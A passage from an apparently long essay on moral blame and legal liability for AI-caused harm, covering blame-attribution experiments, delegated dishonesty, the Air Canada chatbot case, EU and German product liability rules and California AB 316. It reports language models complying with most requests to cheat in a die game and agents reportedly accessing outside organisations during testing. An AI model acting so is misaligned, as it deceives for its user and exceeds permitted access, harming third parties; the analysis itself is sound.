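| One juror's new answer | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Another juror's new answer | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| The remaining juror's new answer | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

Jurors shifted all of the AI's share of the fault to the company in only one of these answers. In 73% of all the answers where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Many of these jurors increased everyone else's share in proportion, but in 27% of the answers the victim or user received more than a proportional increase. Jurors who are told they can't blame the machine therefore won't necessarily blame the company instead.

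Everyone in the experiment got the same explanation about legal persons, and no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list. Some participants may therefore have changed their answers just because they had second thoughts.

### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments seem at first to conflict on whether people blame machines or humans more. Lima and colleagues found less blame for machines, Awad and Levine found equal blame when only one driver made a mistake, and Carro and Lagnado found more blame for an AI that chose to hack banks than for its user.

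Much of the conflict disappears when we compare a person and a machine that did the same thing. Carro and Lagnado's user had only asked for money, so it isn't surprising that the AI got more blame than the user. When a person made the same choice as the AI, the person's blame rating was 94 and the AI's was 74. Machines therefore usually get somewhat less blame than people for the same action, or about as much.

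Advice may be an exception. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that people blamed robot advisers more than human advisers. The difference looked larger when the adviser recommended doing nothing, but the evidence for that was inconclusive.

The experiments also differ in what "the machine" means. In some of their studies, Awad and Levine combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it. A company can be careless in the ordinary sense, so combining the ratings might explain why a fully automated car got as much blame as a human driver.

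The response format also matters. Participants who rate each party on a separate scale can blame everyone a lot, as they did in Kneer and Christen's study. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether people blame a machine more when they think it has a mind. Kneer and Stuart found that people blamed a robot more when they thought it knew the risk, but Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between blaming an AI and seeing AI systems as having self-control or feelings. However, Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems jurors used in daily life, not the one in the story. A juror may think her own chatbot has no self-control but still think the AI in the story should have known better than to delete the data.

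### Whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them

Delegating to a machine could also affect what people do before any harm happens. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed 597 Americans ten rolls of a die and paid them according to the numbers they reported, one cent for a 1 and up to six cents for a 6. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and others told a machine how to report them:

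| How participants reported | What they had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each number | 95% |
| Machine with rules | Specify what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine with training data | Choose one of three sets of examples, from honest to always reporting a 6 | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

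The results were very similar in a second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to tell the machine to lie.

The dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much the reports exceeded the rolls, but random choices would also have raised the reports. The rule-based result is more convincing, because those participants had to specify each lie and a quarter of them still cheated.

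The experiments didn't clearly show that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. About a quarter of the 390 participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language requested some cheating, whether they were instructing a human or a machine. In a tax game where undeclared income reduced the money going to the Red Cross, participants asked machines to declare 83% of their income and humans to declare 85%.

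Human and machine agents differed more in how often they obeyed. About half of the human agents refused requests to cheat as much as possible in the die game, even though they earned more by complying. Three of the four language models that Köbis and colleagues tested complied with 98% of these requests, and the fourth with 79%. Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The participants' own choices in the first two studies didn't depend on how good the language models were. But participants could earn at most 60 cents, and they might be more careful when a lie could seriously hurt someone.

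Other experiments have had less worrying results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where everyone may lose money unless the group contributes enough. Players in that game can protect their own money by cooperating, whereas honesty about a die roll only costs them money. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people were about equally generous towards a language model whether their partner had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random. That experiment partly tested how people treat someone who delegates, so it doesn't contradict Köbis and colleagues' finding about the person who delegates.

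Köbis and colleagues' results matter for Floridi's proposal to hold everyone in a network responsible without fault, because he expects people to take more care if they know in advance that they will be held responsible. A hospital manager who tells a ranking system to save money on ambulances never has to decide that a man with a heart attack should wait. Under Floridi's rule, she couldn't excuse herself by saying she had only set a goal.

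Researchers could test whether this would make her more careful by telling half of the people in the die game that they would have to answer for whatever the machine reported. For now, managers may have reason to expect leniency. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 experiment in which Feier and colleagues found that people in charge could avoid more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to a person.

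## Whether liability without fault can replace moral blame

People may be lenient with a manager who delegates a decision to a machine, but strict liability can still make somebody pay for the harm without proof of fault. If payment gave victims everything they wanted, responsibility gaps wouldn't matter much.

Victims want several things, though. In the emergency-call case, in which a learning system ranked a dying man's call too low, his family might want money to replace his income, a safer line for future callers, an explanation, or someone to condemn what happened as a wrong. Strict liability mainly compensates victims, and it can help deter harm. It does much less to explain a death, and it can't condemn anyone, because a court can order a payment without finding that anybody did wrong.

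### A company that had to answer for its chatbot

Many claims about machines still depend on fault, which is sometimes easy to prove. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot there said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying their ticket. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week, but didn't get the discount.

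The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". The phrase was Rivers's own summary, though a news report reproduced in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) attributes it to the airline. Rivers held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

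Air Canada was found negligent, so the case isn't an example of strict liability. It doesn't show a responsibility gap either, because the airline knew its own policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it.

Moffatt received an admission and later a payment, but never much of an explanation. A year before the tribunal's decision, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but the airline still refused the refund. The tribunal then made it pay. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and the tribunal didn't need that information to reach its decision.

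### What the European rules cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The text originally said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to close this gap.

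The new rules are less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests. One of Floridi's examples of strict liability is the operator of a nuclear plant, who is liable for any damage the plant causes. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable only if its product was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires or than people have a right to expect. The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them.

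Several of the directive's provisions suit learning machines. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect came from software, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, that was still within the manufacturer's control. Matthias thought manufacturers lost responsibility when a machine changed its own rules after the sale. Under the directive, a manufacturer that can still update the machine generally remains liable for those changes.

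One defence preserves part of Matthias's argument. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence is a bit like the knowledge condition for blame, but harder to meet, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company should have known. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

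The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, so he would have got nothing under the directive, although victims can still claim under other national laws.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people make claims outside product liability. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts presume a causal link in some AI cases, unless the defendant disproved it, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission said it expected to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). EAPIL's *European Commission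 Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice of withdrawal to October 6, 2025.

The withdrawal matters most to people harmed by an organisation that uses an AI system but didn't make it. The product rules mostly don't cover such organisations, so victims usually have to prove fault under national law, without the help the proposal would have given them.

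In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new AI liability rules, while the centre-right thinks the EU's AI Act is enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". But the revised directive already treats software in much the same way as a charger.

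A better argument for new rules concerns harm during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed outside organisations while the companies were testing them. A developer may be able to escape the directive by proving that it hadn't yet put the system on the market or into service. The directive also compensates only human beings, so a hacked company couldn't claim. These gaps in the law needn't be responsibility gaps, since a developer that lets an agent break into someone's network during a test has probably been careless.

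### The emergency call under German law

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, scheduled a vote for October 8, 2026, on a law to implement the directive, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The law passed that month and applies from December 9, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Member states can't offer victims more or less protection than the directive does, except where it allows them to, so its wording is a good guide to German cases.

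Suppose a German hospital service buys and installs the ranking system after that date. The developer is the manufacturer. The service normally isn't, although it could become one by commissioning the system or substantially modifying it. The dispatcher isn't liable under these rules at all. The man's heirs can bring his claim, and the result depends on why the system ranked him too low:

| What happened | Likely result under the product rules | Who was to blame |
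|---|---|---|
| The managers cancelled the tests that the developer had recommended. | The developer may have to pay. | The managers |
| The system ranked him low because of a lawnmower in the background. | The developer probably has to pay, unless nobody could have discovered the defect. | Perhaps nobody |
| Everyone took care, and he was one of the 20 in every 1,000 heart attack patients that the system ranks too low. | The family may get nothing. | Probably nobody |

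If the managers cancelled the tests, the developer can argue that the system was safe when used as instructed, and a court would take this into account. But if the court still finds a defect, the service's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family, though the developer might later recover some of the money from the service under national law. The developer could therefore have to pay first, even though it warned about the danger, while the family would normally need to prove fault to get anything from the managers who ignored the warning. This may be a good way to compensate the family, but who pays is a poor guide to who did wrong.

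The lawnmower case suits strict liability better. People often call emergency lines from noisy places, and a system that makes them wait because of the noise has obviously malfunctioned. The court would presume a defect if the family could show that such a malfunction caused the death. Some people die of heart attacks even when an ambulance comes immediately, so causation could be hard to prove. But the court must presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that the link is likely. The family could therefore win even if no one deserved blame.

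The developer has a much better defence when everyone took care, because the system missed fewer heart attacks than the nurses it replaced. The family could answer that the system's whole purpose was to prevent such deaths, and a court has to consider a product's failure to fulfil its purpose. But people aren't entitled to expect a perfect system. If the court found no defect, the family would have neither compensation under these rules nor anyone to blame.

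Victims can therefore go uncompensated under existing product liability law in the same case where it is hardest to find somebody to blame. The directive lets member states use compensation funds when victims can't get paid, but these funds, too, are for people harmed by defective products. To cover this family, Germany would need a fund that compensated people for bad rankings whether or not the system was defective.

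### Autonomy as an excuse in California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm alleged in the lawsuit. The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025. Because the bill sets no start date, it took effect on January 1, 2026, under the usual rule described in GovBuddy's *AB 316*.

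The law doesn't create strict liability. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, about whether they could have foreseen the harm, and about other people's fault. Business groups had worried that an earlier version would exclude such evidence, but the final text explicitly allows it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said that victims would still have to prove every part of their claim, and that it knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defence.

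If the emergency line were in California, AB 316 would stop the developer from avoiding liability merely by saying that the system had acted on its own. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen how the system would change. That is the most plausible reason for a responsibility gap, and the one Matthias's argument depends on. He never claimed that the machine was responsible instead of its maker.

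### Whether having to pay makes people more careful

The California committee describes the threat of liability as a reason for people to act with reasonable care. Strict liability can give them a reason to do more. A developer that pays for every mistake has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the compensation it would save, even if no court would find the developer negligent for skipping it.

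Holding machines liable for every mistake can backfire if people doing the same job are liable only for careless ones. Suppose an emergency line handles 1,000 heart attacks a year, and each mistake that leads to a payment costs €100,000 (an invented figure). Nurses would make 30 mistakes on these calls, three of them careless, and the ranking system would make 20. The operator would pay €300,000 if it used the nurses and €2 million if it used the system, so it would have a financial reason to keep the nurses even though they make more mistakes.

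| Rule | Annual cost with the nurses | Annual cost with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for careless human mistakes and every machine mistake | €300,000 | €2 million |
| Pay for every mistake, whoever makes it | €3 million | €2 million |

Under the more lenient rule for humans, a service that wanted to save money would keep the nurses, and ten more callers a year would wait too long. The European rules reduce this problem because they don't make developers pay for every mistake, but for the same reason the family may get nothing. A fund that covered both human and machine mistakes would pay the family without discouraging the service from using the safer system.

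Liability also deters developers only if victims find out what happened, and a bad ranking is easy to miss. If only one family in ten discovers the mistake, the developer pays for a tenth of the harm and has much less reason to improve the system. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, but only after the family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible.

### How the law differs from Floridi's proposal

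Floridi's proposal to hold everyone in a network responsible without fault includes more people than the European product rules and allows fewer excuses:

| | Floridi's proposal | European product rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Every person, organisation or program that helped cause the outcome | The makers of the product and its defective components, and sometimes importers and other suppliers |
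| What excuses them | Not being involved, with some allowance for those who could do little to avoid the outcome | Among others, that the product wasn't defective, that nobody could have discovered the defect, or that the company never put it on the market |
| How much each bears | Full responsibility | Up to the whole loss, but the victim doesn't collect it more than once |

In the emergency line case, the law treats the dispatcher, who had only seconds to decide, more fairly than Floridi's default does. But the product rules also leave out the managers, who had more control than anyone over how people used the system. Floridi's proposal is better in that respect.

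Joint and several liability is a good way to hold several parties each liable for the full cost of a harm. Suppose the family's loss is €300,000, and both the developer and the maker of a speech-recognition component are liable. The family can collect the full amount from either company, but no more than €300,000 in total, and the company that pays can seek a share from the other. The family doesn't have to work out who caused how much, and still gets paid if one company is bankrupt.

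Floridi separates moral responsibility from legal liability, so full responsibility needn't mean that each party pays in full. Full responsibility makes more sense as a duty to explain one's own part fully, however many others share that duty. For example, the developer's explanation of its software can't replace the managers' explanation of why they bought it and how they tested it.

### Whether compensation is enough

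When everyone has taken care, there is a good case for stopping at compensation. If nobody wronged the man, demanding that somebody admit to it means demanding a false confession. Money can make up for part of his family's loss. A fund that didn't investigate fault could pay sooner, without a search for a culprit among the staff. It might also make explanations more honest, since managers who expect a negligence claim have a reason to say as little as possible.

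But a payment doesn't show whether a developer was careful or callous. Suppose one developer could prevent 20 deaths by spending €3 million on tests, but skips the tests because compensating for the deaths would cost only €2 million. Another takes every reasonable precaution, and its system still kills someone. Under strict liability, both might pay the same amount for each death, although only the first did something terrible.

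Courts therefore still need a way to decide who was at fault. The directive leaves national negligence laws in place, so families can sue for negligence as well as under strict liability. American juries can also award punitive damages, as one did against Tesla after the Key Largo crash. Courts can use these remedies to condemn a company's conduct, but to do so they have to find fault, a step that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

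Victims may also be owed an explanation when no one was at fault. The directive helps a little, because a court can order the developer to present evidence in an understandable form. But the order covers only what is necessary for the claim, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that values its secrets more than the money could accept this presumption and pay compensation without explaining what happened.

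Kiener's blameless lorry driver shows why this would leave something out. If the driver's insurer compensated the dead child's parents but he refused to speak to them, he would still owe them an answer. The emergency line's managers likewise owe the man's family an account, and can acknowledge that their service failed him even if nobody acted wrongly.

Some relatives will also want somebody to admit to having wronged him. If nobody did, neither a court nor the managers can honestly give them that.

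The law can still require an explanation separately from any payment. The American investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe published a detailed account of its causes without assigning blame or awarding money. Germany could have a similar body investigate deaths on emergency lines, including those for which nobody has to pay.
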